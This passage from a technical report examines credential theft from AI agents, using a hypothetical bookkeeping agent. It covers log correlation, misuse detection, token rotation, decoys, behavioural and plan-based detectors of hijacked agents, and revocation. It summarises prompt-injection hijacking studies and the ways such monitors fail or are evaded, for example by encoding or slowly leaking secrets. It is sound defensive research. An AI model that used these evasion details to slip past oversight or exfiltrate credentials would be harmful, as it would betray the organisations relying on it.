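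The evidence of the Composio theft was similarly split. Composio knew the attacker's network addresses, but GitHub had the records of requests made with the leaked GitHub tokens.

No common format exists for joining such records. Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session that could lead to a working group on the problem. In her request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, she argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happens but lack a shared way to connect the user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft two months later, but it remains their own proposal.

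The proposed solution is to send shared identifiers with each request, so that an auditor can later match the entries in different logs. The identifiers could be put inside the token, where a thief would copy them too, or sent separately in the header of each web request. In the second case, a thief would have to supply them for every request, and might leave them out or invent them. That could expose the theft, but only if the bank refused such requests or somebody checked the identifiers against the firm's own records.

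The September version of the draft adds an option in which each agent keeps its own store of records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. This removes the need for a separate store, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. The option would do little against a credential thief, who runs no such store and has no reason to send anyone a record.

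Joining records also reduces privacy. An identifier that lets an auditor follow an agent from one service to the next would let others track both the agent and the person it works for. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the delegation chain with a code that only the originating organisation can decode. Both options make it harder for a bank to notice an inconsistency on its own. Otsuka and colleagues regard the conflict as unsolved, because investigators need to link events that privacy requires keeping separate.

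### Logs that nobody kept, or that the customer cannot see

Much of this assumes that the bank logged each read, but a bank might log payments carefully and hardly log reads at all. The timeline's fourth column would then be almost empty for the entire theft. The draft would have services record every request, but it adds stronger protection only for "consequential" records and doesn't specify which records those are. A service might reasonably decide that reading one invoice is inconsequential, even though reading 8,400 of them is not.

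A log may also expire before anyone needs it. If the bank kept its record of reads for 14 days, the firm would find only entries from day 19 onwards when it looked on day 33. The entries for the 2,800 reads in the first seven days of the theft would be gone, and the firm might conclude that the theft began on day 19.

Sometimes the log exists but the customer cannot see all of it. In the Drift theft, companies had to ask Salesforce for the attacker's exact queries. The bookkeeping firm likewise depends on its bank for records, and its contract may give it a monthly statement of payments but no right to see who read its files.

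Organisations often fail to keep their own records as well. Otsuka and colleagues cite Gravitee's finding that organisations report 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern their agents but actively monitor or secure an average of only 47.1 per cent of them. Organisations also can't check the logs of agents they don't know about, and in Okta's survey, 47 per cent of security executives were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisation.

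Stricter rules can make this worse. Otsuka and colleagues argue that if a company blocks every agent without an approved credential, employees with useful but unapproved agents will move them to systems outside the company's control. The company then has no log of those agents. This is a structural argument, and they do not measure how often it happens.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened. It also does not help if the operators of all the systems collude to hide something. A bank that never built a log of reads leaves the firm with the same lack of evidence, even if it had no intent to hide anything.

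### What stronger logs add

Even if the bank logs every read and keeps the entries for years, the firm may still worry that somebody will change them. Tamper-evident logs make such changes detectable. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft combines two further techniques, attestation and a transparency service. To show whether a record is authentic, attestation attaches evidence about the system that produced it, such as which program was running and how it was configured. This evidence can range from the producer's own signed statement to a verdict from an independent verifier. A transparency service keeps a public or shared log to which it can only add entries, and issues a receipt for each. After that, nobody can deny that the record existed in that form at that time, or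 show different auditors different versions of the history.

These protections are useful after a theft. The Drift attacker left the logs intact, but a thief who got further into a service's systems might try to delete them. An outside receipt would make the deletion obvious and stop the service from quietly rewriting its records to avoid blame.

But all of these techniques protect an entry as the service wrote it. Take an entry from day 20, "bookkeeping agent, read invoice 4,117". The bank can sign it, attest that its logging software was running properly, and register it with two transparency services. All of that evidence would be genuine, but the entry would still be wrong, because the thief read the invoice. The techniques may even make the wrong attribution more persuasive, since a reader could easily take valid signatures and receipts as proof of who acted.

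In a test, Salas altered or deleted six kinds of record in turn, and each time tamper protection stopped the system from reconstructing the history. But the ledger that omitted eight real actions passed, because nobody had tampered with it.

Attestation could do more if it covered the sender of a request as well as the system that logs it. The bank might require each request to carry fresh evidence that it came from the approved agent software. A thief on another computer could not easily produce this evidence, and Kühlewind and Birkholz note that missing evidence is worth recording. The bank could then refuse such requests, or log the missing evidence and so have a sign of the thief from day 12 onwards.

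Attestation evidence would be less useful if the attacker worked through the agent. A hijacked agent runs the approved software in the approved configuration, and attestation would correctly confirm this while the agent carried out the attacker's orders. Otsuka and colleagues add that secure hardware, which often supplies such evidence, can itself be replicated across machines, and that one agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous copies. One more copy would not look unusual to a service that routinely handles so many.

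The most useful change to the log may be a simpler one, in which the bank records what it observed about each request separately from its conclusion about who acted. The observations would include the network address, the key used to sign the request, if there was one, and any evidence about the sender. On day 33, the bank could then revise the conclusion "the agent read this invoice" by adding a new entry and leaving the old one intact. If the bank had kept only the agent's name, the firm would know that 93 per cent of the reads were probably the thief's, but not which ones.

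## When can a theft be detected from the records?

In the bookkeeping example, the firm learned of the theft from a supplier on day 33, although the bank had been logging the thief's reads since day 12. The records could have given an earlier warning if they contained an event that was impossible with only the agent using the credential, or one that was merely unusual for this agent. The firm can safely have its systems shut off the credential automatically in the first case, but in the second someone has to investigate first, because the agent may have caused the unusual event itself.

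### Evidence that honest behaviour cannot produce

*Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) shows when misuse can be detected without false alarms. The paper calls every party to an exchange, human or machine, an "agent", but we use "participant" here to avoid confusion with AI agents. It assumes an attacker who can do anything a participant can, and can also remove messages from the network and copy secrets from a participant's storage, but cannot forge a signature without the right key.

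A trace is a complete history of what the participants and the attacker did. Tr(P, A) is the set of all traces that can occur when participants follow the protocol P and face the attacker A. The event compromise(k) means that the attacker copied the secret k, and detect(k) means that a participant raised the alarm about it. Detection is sound if, for every trace tr in Tr(P, A) and every secret k:

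detect(k) ∈ tr ⇒ compromise(k) ∈ tr

Soundness means that nobody raises an alarm about a secret unless the attacker has copied it. A system that never raised an alarm would be sound but miss every theft, so Milner and colleagues prove separately which thefts a particular protocol will expose.

Their main limiting result is that the participants cannot soundly detect a theft if their combined memory afterwards is exactly what it could have been after some history without a theft. If they raised the alarm after the theft, they would also raise it in the innocent history, where it would be false. This holds even if the participants compare everything they know without interference from the attacker. Milner's thesis, *Detecting the misuse of secrets* (2018), concludes that protocols that detect misuse must keep a memory of earlier events. A bank that checks each signed token but keeps no record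 of the request therefore has no sound way to detect a copy, however good its cryptography is.

Milner and colleagues prove that a theft can become observable in only three ways:

| What the participant observes | What it has to remember | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a message that no honest history could contain | nothing | a message signed with the agent's key announces that someone has stolen the key |
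| messages that are possible separately but not together | the earlier messages | two requests use the same single-use token |
| a message that requires an action the participant never took | its own actions | the bank's log contains a read that the agent never requested |

These are called trace-independent inconsistency, contradiction and acausality. The first is unlikely in practice because few thieves would openly reveal the theft. A participant can keep contradictory messages and show them to others as proof. Acausal evidence is less persuasive to outsiders, who have to trust the participant's account of what it did.

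One of their protocols uses a simple counter. Applied to the bookkeeping agent, it would work like this:

1. The bank gives the agent a fresh random number.
2. The agent signs its request, including that number, with its private key.
3. The bank checks the signature and the number, adds one to its count of the agent's requests, and returns the new count in a signed reply.
4. The agent checks that the count has gone up by exactly one since its own last request.

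By the end of day 11, the agent has made 300 reads. If a thief with a copy of its key makes the next read, the bank's count rises to 301, and the agent's own next read is numbered 302 instead of 301. The skipped number shows that somebody else has used the key. If the agent spreads its 30 daily reads evenly, the skip appears within about 48 minutes of the thief's first read.

Milner and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to verify that, if the attacker does not have the bank's key, every alarm in this protocol is genuine. They also verified, under the same assumption, that if the agent completes an exchange without an alarm, all its earlier exchanges were genuine. An attacker with both keys could make the two counts match again. To prevent this, each message can include a hash of all the random numbers exchanged so far, which the attacker cannot reset.

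Their proofs also assume that a participant never runs two exchanges with the same partner at once, which AI agents often do. If five copies of the bookkeeping agent shared one key, each would raise false alarms when the other four increased the count. The bank would need a separate key and counter for each copy.

### Refresh tokens that work once

Refresh-token rotation applies a similar idea to OAuth. The IETF's current security advice, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, includes this measure. In the example so far, the bookkeeping agent has used one refresh token for all 90 days. With rotation, the authorisation server issues a new refresh token every time the agent renews its access token. The server cancels the old refresh token but keeps a record that the two are connected.

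Suppose the thief copies the agent's current refresh token, A, together with its login secret:

| Time on day 12 | What happens | What the authorisation server does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | the agent renews its access token | issues refresh token A |
| 10:10 | the thief copies A | nothing |
| 10:30 | the thief presents A | issues refresh token B to the thief and cancels A |
| 11:00 | the agent presents A | recognises A as already used and cancels B |

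If the thief had waited until 11:10, the agent would have used A first, and the thief's attempt to use it would have triggered the alarm. In both cases the server receives a token that has already been used but cannot determine which party is the thief, so it cancels the currently valid refresh token. The firm's manager then has to approve the agent again.

In Section 5, the thief found the refresh token in a backup. If the token had been rotated at each hourly renewal, the backup copy would usually have been out of date within an hour, so the thief's first attempt to use it would probably have revealed the theft.

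Rotation does not expose a theft if the real agent is no longer running. Suppose the firm stopped using the agent on day 11 but forgot to withdraw its approval, and the thief then copied the last refresh token, A. The agent does not present A at 11:00, so the server receives only the thief's A, then B, then C, the same unbroken sequence that the agent would have produced. Milner and colleagues describe this as indistinguishable from honest use, because the attacker has all the secrets and behaves as the owner would, and the owner never acts again. Abandoned agents with live credentials are therefore especially attractive to a thief willing to wait, and a firm has good reason to revoke a credential on the day it stops using it.

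Detection also depends on the owner in a protocol that Milner and colleagues designed for the identity cards of US defence staff. If the owner uses the real card after the theft, the system detects the clone the first time somebody tries to use it. Otherwise, the clone works until the owner next uses the real card.

Rotation also cannot reveal a thief who copies only an access token, because that thief never visits the authorisation server.

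Reuse of a refresh token does not always prove theft. If the connection fails after the server issues token B, the agent never receives B and retries with the old token, A. The server could receive the same request after a theft, so by Milner and colleagues' result an alarm based on reuse alone cannot be sound. Tonge's *Refresh token clause readability*, from the drafting of an OpenID security standard, quotes a rule that forbids rotation unless such a retry succeeds. The rule spares honest agents, but the server may also mistake a thief's attempt for a retry.

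Services may also have to switch such protections on. According to django-oauth-toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*, this software library has a setting to enforce each of the IETF's recommendations, but these settings are currently off by default.

### Comparing the agent's log with the service's

The agent's software can compare the bank's log with the requests it made and identify any it never sent. The bank cannot find this kind of evidence, called acausal evidence, on its own. Milner and colleagues give the example of public logs of website certificates, where a website's owner can spot a certificate that nobody at the site requested.

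People can make this kind of check too, when a mail provider lists their recent logins, but Milner and colleagues note that users often ignore such lists or forget when they logged in. An agent's software can remember every request, which makes the comparison easier to automate. The comparison worked in Salas's test in Section 5, but the bookkeeping firm would need several things to do the same:

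- **A complete log from the agent.** It must include retries and the requests of every copy of the agent. Otherwise the firm will mistake honest requests for a thief's.
- **The bank's record of each request.** A monthly total would show that something was wrong but not which reads were the thief's.
- **A way to match the entries.** The agent could attach a new random identifier to every request. Matching by time and invoice number alone might confuse the agent's read with a thief's read of the same invoice.
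- **A log outside the thief's reach.** A thief who could write to the agent's log could add the missing entries.

The firm also has to allow for delays, because one log may record a request a few seconds before the other. It could wait a minute before treating an unmatched read as the thief's, which is still far quicker than 21 days.

Comparing the two logs does not reveal that an agent has been hijacked, because the agent itself makes the attacker's requests. Both logs contain the payment to the attacker, with the same identifier and amount, so they match even though the firm never authorised the payment. The same happens if an attacker takes over the manager's account and gives the agent orders.

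### Decoy credentials

A firm can also plant decoy credentials, like those in Section 3, that no legitimate program would present. It could put a false bank token in the same folder as the agent's real one and ask the bank to report any attempt to use it. A thief who copied the folder and tried both tokens would trigger an alarm, even if the real agent had stopped running long before.

Decoys avoid the main weakness of rotation because they don't depend on the owner doing anything. But they work only if the thief tries them, so they won't detect a thief who takes only the real token.

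A decoy within an agent's reach needs more care, because an honest agent looking for a way to finish its task might find the false token and try it. Rassul and Rashid (2026) therefore recommend in *AgentShield* that false credentials be placed only where a legitimate agent has no reason to look. They gave test agents three kinds of protection: fake tools with openly malicious names, five false credentials, and lists of approved values for details such as payees. Software checked every tool call before the agent could carry it out.

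Across 512 attacks on each model, the system flagged 117 of the 129 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. These results provide little evidence about decoy credentials, which never triggered an alarm in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to open the files containing them. The decoys did trigger alarms in separate attacks aimed at stealing credentials.

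The detection rates are also uncertain. In another part of the study, GPT-5-mini faced the same number of attacks without any defence, and none succeeded. Rassul and Rashid do not reconcile this result with the 125 successes, so "successful" may mean different things in the two tests.

Software can scan the text an agent sends out for a decoy credential, but *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that encoding a secret or leaking it gradually can hide it from such monitoring. It is more reliable for the service that receives credentials to check for the decoy, since a thief has to present a credential exactly to use it.

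### What counts as unusual for an agent?

When the records contain no contradiction, a defender can still look for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Statistical systems compare new activity with a baseline, a description of what is normal for a particular user or program. They usually consider the source, timing, number and order of requests.

Login location is a good way to detect a theft if an agent always uses the same network addresses, as Drift did. But many agents run in cloud data centres and share addresses with other programs. Logins from Madrid and Tokyo an hour apart suggest a theft when the account belongs to a person, but an agent with copies in both cities produces them every day.

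Timing is also less informative, because the bookkeeping agent works around the clock, whereas an employee who downloads files at three in the morning may attract attention.

The number of reads would have helped the bookkeeping firm detect the theft, because it jumped on day 12. But a request from the manager to check last year's accounts could have caused the same jump, and heavy legitimate use helped to hide the theft from METR.

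The sequence of requests can reveal a change of purpose that the total does not. An engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggested watching for changes in which tools an agent uses, such as a sustained rise in running code together with a drop in saving work. Detection is harder with agents because an agent given the same task twice may choose different tools or call them in a different order. A new task or an update to the model also changes the pattern.

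A thief is also hard to spot among parallel copies of an agent. If the copies work on different tasks under one credential, their combined traffic varies widely, and the defender can build a useful baseline only if the records separate the copies.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that detecting gradual changes requires baselines maintained across sessions, and that current software for deploying agents does not provide them.

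### How well does behavioural detection work?

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests what happens when another person takes over an agent's session midway. This scenario is closest to the captured instruction channel in Section 2. Shavit works at Silverfort, which sells identity security.

He joined recorded agent tasks into artificial sessions of about 51 calls each for twelve imaginary users. Each user had a typical mix of email, calendar and file tasks and a typical pace. In the takeover sessions, the later tasks came from the user whose habits differed most from the original user's. The behavioural detectors measured which tools the user's agent called, how much the details of the calls varied, and the time between calls.

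He also tested a very different method. A language model reads the user's request and writes a plan of the tools and details the task should need, before the agent has read any outside text. Ordinary software then compares each call with the plan. The table gives the share of the attacker's calls that each method found when it also flagged 5 per cent of honest calls:

| Attack | Best behavioural detector | Comparison with the plan |
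|---|---|---|
| another person takes over | 24.2% | 5.3% |
| the user's behaviour changes gradually | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| planted text hijacks the agent | 12.1% | 76.2% |

A method that flagged calls at random would score 5 per cent. Checking calls against the plan does not detect a takeover, because the software writes a new plan from the new person's requests and the calls then fit it. Shavit suggests basing the plan on the user's permanent role instead, but has not tested this.

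Even the 24.2 per cent comes with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which means two or three false alarms on average in an honest session of 51 calls. The setting also made detection easier, because the attacker's habits were as different from the user's as the test allowed. In shorter sessions, detectors that had to learn a user's habits within the session did little better than chance. Shavit could not repeat the test on his company's logs, because they covered only one service and many clients shared addresses.

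His 76.2 per cent figure for hijacked agents may not apply to newer models either, because the recordings came from GPT-4o. When he tried the attacks on GPT-5.2, none of 20 succeeded, so there were no hijackings for the method to detect.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that mixed attacks with honest activity, between 16 and 86 per cent of samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. For instance, about half the samples used to test *TraceAegis* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) were attacks. This detector learns normal patterns from network records of tool calls, without access to the agent's internal workings. If an organisation has only one attack among thousands of sessions, most alerts could be false even from a detector that did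 well in such tests.

Abbasi and colleagues ran several detectors on two sets of agent records, the synthetic AgentDrift and the recorded runs of AgentDojo. The detectors judged each session after it had finished. The last column estimates how many alerts would be real if 2 per cent of sessions contained a successful attack:

| Detector and test data | Attacks found | Honest sessions flagged | Alerts that would be real |
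|---|---|---|---|
| tool counts and general behaviour, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| sequence of tool calls, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

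The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift records performed no better than chance on AgentDojo records. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that has a language model judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. It did not need training on either set of records.

Detectors can score well by learning accidental features of the test data. A detector that read the full text of each session was almost perfect on AgentDrift, but its strongest sign of a harmless session was the word "2026". The program that generated the records had used different templates for harmless and attacked sessions. High scores on such data may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can recognise a real theft.

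Unfamiliar tools also caused false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the sequence detector, to simulate an agent with only unfamiliar tools, the share of honest sessions it flagged rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. Training the detector with some tool names hidden kept the rate between 5.3 and 7.0 per cent. A firm that regularly gives its agents new tools would need a detector trained this way, and should check the alarm threshold on its own traffic.

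The evidence is mixed on how well detectors handle new tasks. Abbasi and colleagues saw no clear loss in performance when the tasks were new but the tools were familiar. They contrast this with Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), where a detector based on tool names and similar details became much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Zavrak's detector, which also reads the content of tool calls, likewise works only after a session has ended, so it can help investigators but cannot block an action.

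Neither Shavit nor Abbasi and colleagues tested a case in which a thief uses a copied token to send requests directly to a service, and the service has to detect the theft from the requests alone.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if thefts are rare. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 requests from agents each day, of which thieves send 50. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the thieves' requests and only 0.1 per cent of honest ones:

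| | Requests | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| from thieves | 50 | 99% | about 50 |
| honest | 999,950 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| total | 1,000,000 | | about 1,050 |

Only about 4.7 per cent of the alerts are real. The general formula, which Abbasi and colleagues also use, is:

share of real alerts = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of requests that are malicious, T the share of malicious requests that the detector flags, and F the share of honest requests that it flags. In the example, π is 0.00005. Raising T from 99 to 100 per cent would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. To make half the alerts real, the bank would have to reduce F to about one honest request in 20,000.

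Small tests cannot show that the false-alarm rate is as low as in the bank's example. Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.79 per cent. That is nearly eight times the bank's rate, although their figure is per task and the bank's is per request.

The bank could check each alert before acting on it. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI system that investigates security alerts. The system kept 97.1 per cent of the real alerts and dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false ones. At those rates, the bank would be left with about 48 real alerts and 266 false ones, so about 15 per cent would be real. *SIR-Bench* also estimates that experienced human analysts keep 85 to 90 per cent of real alerts and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false ones, which would give a similar result. However, the test contained more real alerts than false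 ones, and the system might do worse at the bank, where false alerts far outnumber real ones.

### Combining several requests

The bank can do much better if it judges a group of requests together. Suppose its million daily requests come from 10,000 agents that make 100 requests each, and that one thief sends all 50 malicious requests under a single agent's credential. The bank now raises an alert only when several of the 100 requests under one credential look suspicious. If false alarms occur independently of one another, the results are:

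| Suspicious requests needed for an alert | False alerts a day |
|---|---|
| at least 1 | about 950 |
| at least 2 | about 46 |
| at least 3 | about 1.5 |
| at least 4 | about 0.04, or one every four weeks |

The detector flags nearly all 50 of the thief's requests, so the thief is almost certain to exceed even the highest threshold. However, the thief can make several requests before the bank raises the alarm. The bank might therefore hold each payment request the detector flags for review, and use the combined rule only for reads.

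These figures are optimistic because false alarms are rarely independent. If the firm asks its agent to check a whole year's accounts, many honest requests will look suspicious at once. A bank can reduce this problem by combining different kinds of evidence, such as an unfamiliar address, an unusual volume and a request missing from the agent's own log. The missing request would be the strongest evidence, because a large honest task does not produce one if the log is complete.

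Detecting a theft by combining requests also depends on how the requests are grouped. If the 50 malicious requests came under 50 different credentials, each agent would have only one suspicious request, and a threshold of two would miss the theft. The bank could instead group requests by network address or by the data requested. It may also need to group them across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes a simulated attempt to collect credentials in which five suspicious messages are spread over 25 sessions, and a system that examined the full log connected them.

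When an attacker uses one supplier's agents against many customers, each customer sees only its own part of the activity. The supplier may be able to see all of it, but *Signals in the Noise* points out that suppliers have no obligation to disclose patterns across customers.

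## How is a stolen credential shut off, and how is the record corrected?

On the morning of day 33, the bookkeeping firm has only a supplier's complaint to go on, so it may want to suspend the agent's credential while it investigates. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, distinguish suspension, which an administrator can lift, from revocation, which should be permanent. Once the firm is sure of the theft, it has five things to shut off:

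1. the refresh token, so that the thief cannot collect new access tokens
2. the login secret that the thief copied with it
3. any access tokens the thief already holds
4. any credentials that other agents obtained through the bookkeeping agent
5. any access the agent has at other organisations

The bank's authorisation server can cancel the refresh token and issue a new secret within minutes. Before the firm approves the agent again, it also has to secure the backup where the thief found the old credentials, or the thief could copy the new ones. Securing the backup alone would not be enough, because the thief would still have copies of the old credentials, as in the Context.ai break-in.

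### Why a revoked token can keep working

The firm's access tokens are self-contained, so the bank can check them without contacting the authorisation server (Section 1). Revoking a token changes an entry in the server's database but not the token itself, so the bank may keep accepting it for up to an hour unless the bank checks with the server or the server notifies the bank.

If the bank checked the token with the server on every request, it would learn of a revocation at once, but each request would take longer and the bank would depend on the server being available. It could instead reuse each answer for a while. King and colleagues suggest refreshing the answer every few minutes where security matters most and hourly where the risk is lower, though an hourly refresh would hardly improve on waiting for a 60-minute token to expire. They also advise services to tolerate clock differences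 of about five minutes, so a 60-minute token may be accepted for 65 minutes.

The bank also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the server. King and colleagues propose that high-security services refuse the request, while others could accept it, log it and check later. Accepting first and checking later is better suited to a request to read a public price list than to a payment.

### How much the thief can do in the meantime

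The exposure window runs from the moment the thief gains control until the credential stops working everywhere. If the thief works at a steady rate, the damage is:

actions by the thief = rate × (time to detect + time for revocation to spread + remaining token life)

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses the same sum without the detection time to estimate how much an agent can do after someone revokes its authority. The last two terms are added because a server that has not yet received the revocation may issue one more token, which stays valid for its full lifetime.

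In the bookkeeping example, the thief read 400 invoices a day for 21 days, which makes 8,400. The bank runs the authorisation server itself, so the revocation has no distance to travel. The thief had not started reading on day 33, but at the same average rate a last hour of token life would have added about 17 reads. The table shows what would have changed that total:

| Time to detect | Life of an access token | Most reads by the thief |
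|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 60 minutes | 8,417 |
| 21 days | 5 minutes | 8,401 |
| 14 days | 60 minutes | 5,617 |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 33 |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 18 |

Short-lived access tokens help little when the thief has the refresh token, because the thief can use it to get new ones until somebody notices. Cutting their lifetime from an hour to five minutes would have prevented about 15 reads, while noticing the theft a week earlier would have prevented 2,800. Token lifetime is important only when the theft is detected within hours or when the thief has only an access token.

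The steady rate is also a simplification, because a thief who realised the firm was investigating could spend the last hour downloading everything that remained.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares four ways to limit what happens after revocation. He simulated one agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time and loses its authority at the start:

| How the credential stops working | Limit on operations after revocation | Operations in the simulation |
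|---|---|---|
| the server sends out the revocation at once | rate × network delay | 500 |
| the holder's access is checked at intervals | rate × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| the credential expires | rate × token life | 6,000 |
| the credential allows 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

With the last method, the operation limit, a faster agent cannot do more. South also recommends limiting credentials by number of operations, since revocation may arrive late. But the simulated results from Parakhin, who works for the identity company Okta, match his formulas exactly because the agent's speed never varied, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real systems. In a second simulation, with ten slower agents in a delegation chain, the operation limit did no better than expiry, allowing an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations compared with 29.9 for expiry.

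An operation limit would have done little for the bookkeeping firm before day 33, because the thief could have used the refresh token to get a new allowance whenever the old one ran out. The bank would also have to do the counting, since a thief would ignore a counter in the agent's own software. As Parakhin points out, revoking a credential does not remove what its holder has already learned, so the thief still has the 8,400 invoices.

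### Work the bank has already accepted

Suppose the thief had used the stolen token on day 32 to schedule a payment for day 35. The bank would have checked the token when it accepted the order, but might not check it again before sending the money. In that case, revoking the token on day 33 would not stop the payment.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, study how an agent's authority can survive after it is revoked, in queued jobs, scheduled tasks, reservations and credentials that the agent passed to others. In their example, a controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but a worker in another system can still complete the task using a message waiting in that system's queue.

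One proposed solution gives each grant a version number. To shut the grant off, the system retires the current version and issues nothing more under it. Every service involved must then block any action that relies on the old version, even one it had already queued, and account for everything it accepted before the block. The final result is one of three: the grant can have no further effect, it can still have one, or the evidence is incomplete. If a service doesn't reply, the evidence counts as incomplete, however long the system waits.

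In the tests, a late action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the version. The barrier stopped the late action in two further runs, and it kept working when a program restarted or an outdated one tried again. The tests were small and involved no real outside services, but they do support having the firm ask the bank for a list of pending orders as well as confirmation that the token no longer works.

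### Revoking a delegation chain

The bookkeeping agent may have passed some of its authority to other agents. Suppose the firm also has a tax agent, and both agents send payment runs to the same payment agent. After the theft, the firm withdraws all the authority the bookkeeping agent delegated. The payment agent should stop handling the bookkeeping agent's payments, but it still has valid authority from the tax agent.

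Liu and colleagues define which agents should lose their authority altogether. They treat the grants as a network G, in which e is the grant that someone withdraws:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a principal by an unbroken chain of grants, and \ removes one set from another. An agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it went through e. The formula applies only when one valid chain is enough, so it does not fit a payment that needs two approvals.

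Simpler rules can revoke too much or too little. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals using records from test workflows. Revoking everything below the withdrawn grant wrongly cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had authority from elsewhere. Revoking only within one organisation left some agents active in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation. The workflows were artificial, so the results do not measure how often these errors happen in practice.

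Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is suitable when someone has compromised its key. The firm can therefore revoke all the bookkeeping agent's credentials and use the formula for the agents below it. The firm should withdraw the affected grants together. If the payment agent had two grants and both were compromised, a system that checked them one at a time would find each time that the other grant remained, and would leave the agent running. In random networks, this mistake left at least one agent active in about 21 per cent of the cases tested.

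None of this delivers the revocation. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, points out that the token exchange standard described in Section 1 leaves that to whoever implements it. Under his draft, an individual proposal to the IETF from July, when a principal revokes a delegation, the server must disable that token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. The server must also report how many tokens it disabled. That number could be a clue to misuse if it is higher than the firm expected, for example seven instead of two.

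Sweeney can set such short deadlines because the agent never holds the real credential. A delegation server keeps it and gives the agent a substitute token, ideally valid for 15 minutes. The agent sends each request to the server, which checks the substitute and contacts the service itself. Sweeney claims that this eliminates credential theft as a way to attack. It does protect against theft from the agent, but the server becomes a store of other people's credentials, as Composio was, and a thief who stole one from the server could use it directly with the service. The draft gives no measurements of how quickly a working system meets its deadlines.

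Some tokens are harder to track because their holders can narrow them and pass them on without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one answer, "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which lapse by default. An agent must regularly prove that it is still live, or the agents below it lose their authority. The firm can therefore cut those agents off without finding them, but a thief with the first agent's key could presumably send the proofs until the firm revoked that key.

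### Restricting agents before revocation

The firm may want to limit the payment agent before it has determined whether the credential was stolen. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) propose a system that restricts agents while their credentials remain valid. They distinguish the authority an agent was originally granted, D, from the authority it may use at time t, E(t). The usable authority can shrink and recover, but it must always stay within the original grant (E(t) ⊆ D).

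In the main example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which may read and write. A monitoring system then reports a problem with A. Under the policy, permission to write depends on A's condition but permission to read does not, so C may now only read. If the report on A is missing or out of date, the system refuses the write. Restrictions can also travel up the chain. If C reads something malicious, the system can limit B's work on the same task without affecting B's other tasks.

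On day 33, the bank could use such a rule to hold any payment that began with the bookkeeping agent and still let the payment agent continue with the tax agent's work. Khan and Syed have tested the idea only on worked examples, and they leave detection to other systems. They also treat stolen credentials as separate from their central problem because, they say, existing identity checks can deal with them. That is too optimistic for a copied bearer token, which passes all the bank's checks. Their restrictions would still be useful once somebody suspected the theft.

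### Telling other organisations

The bank's revocation does not affect an account that the agent holds elsewhere, such as with a tax software company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that an organisation can control all the agents in its own system but loses that control once other organisations are involved. It then depends on shared rules, and there may be nobody to enforce them on the open internet.

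The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives organisations a common way to send each other security messages. One set of messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes during a session, such as its revocation. The other, Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC), covers account security and includes a message for reporting a compromised credential. Both a revoked session and a compromised credential give the recipient reason to refuse the next request, but a compromise is also a reason to review earlier ones. South expects the framework to spread revocations in near real time.

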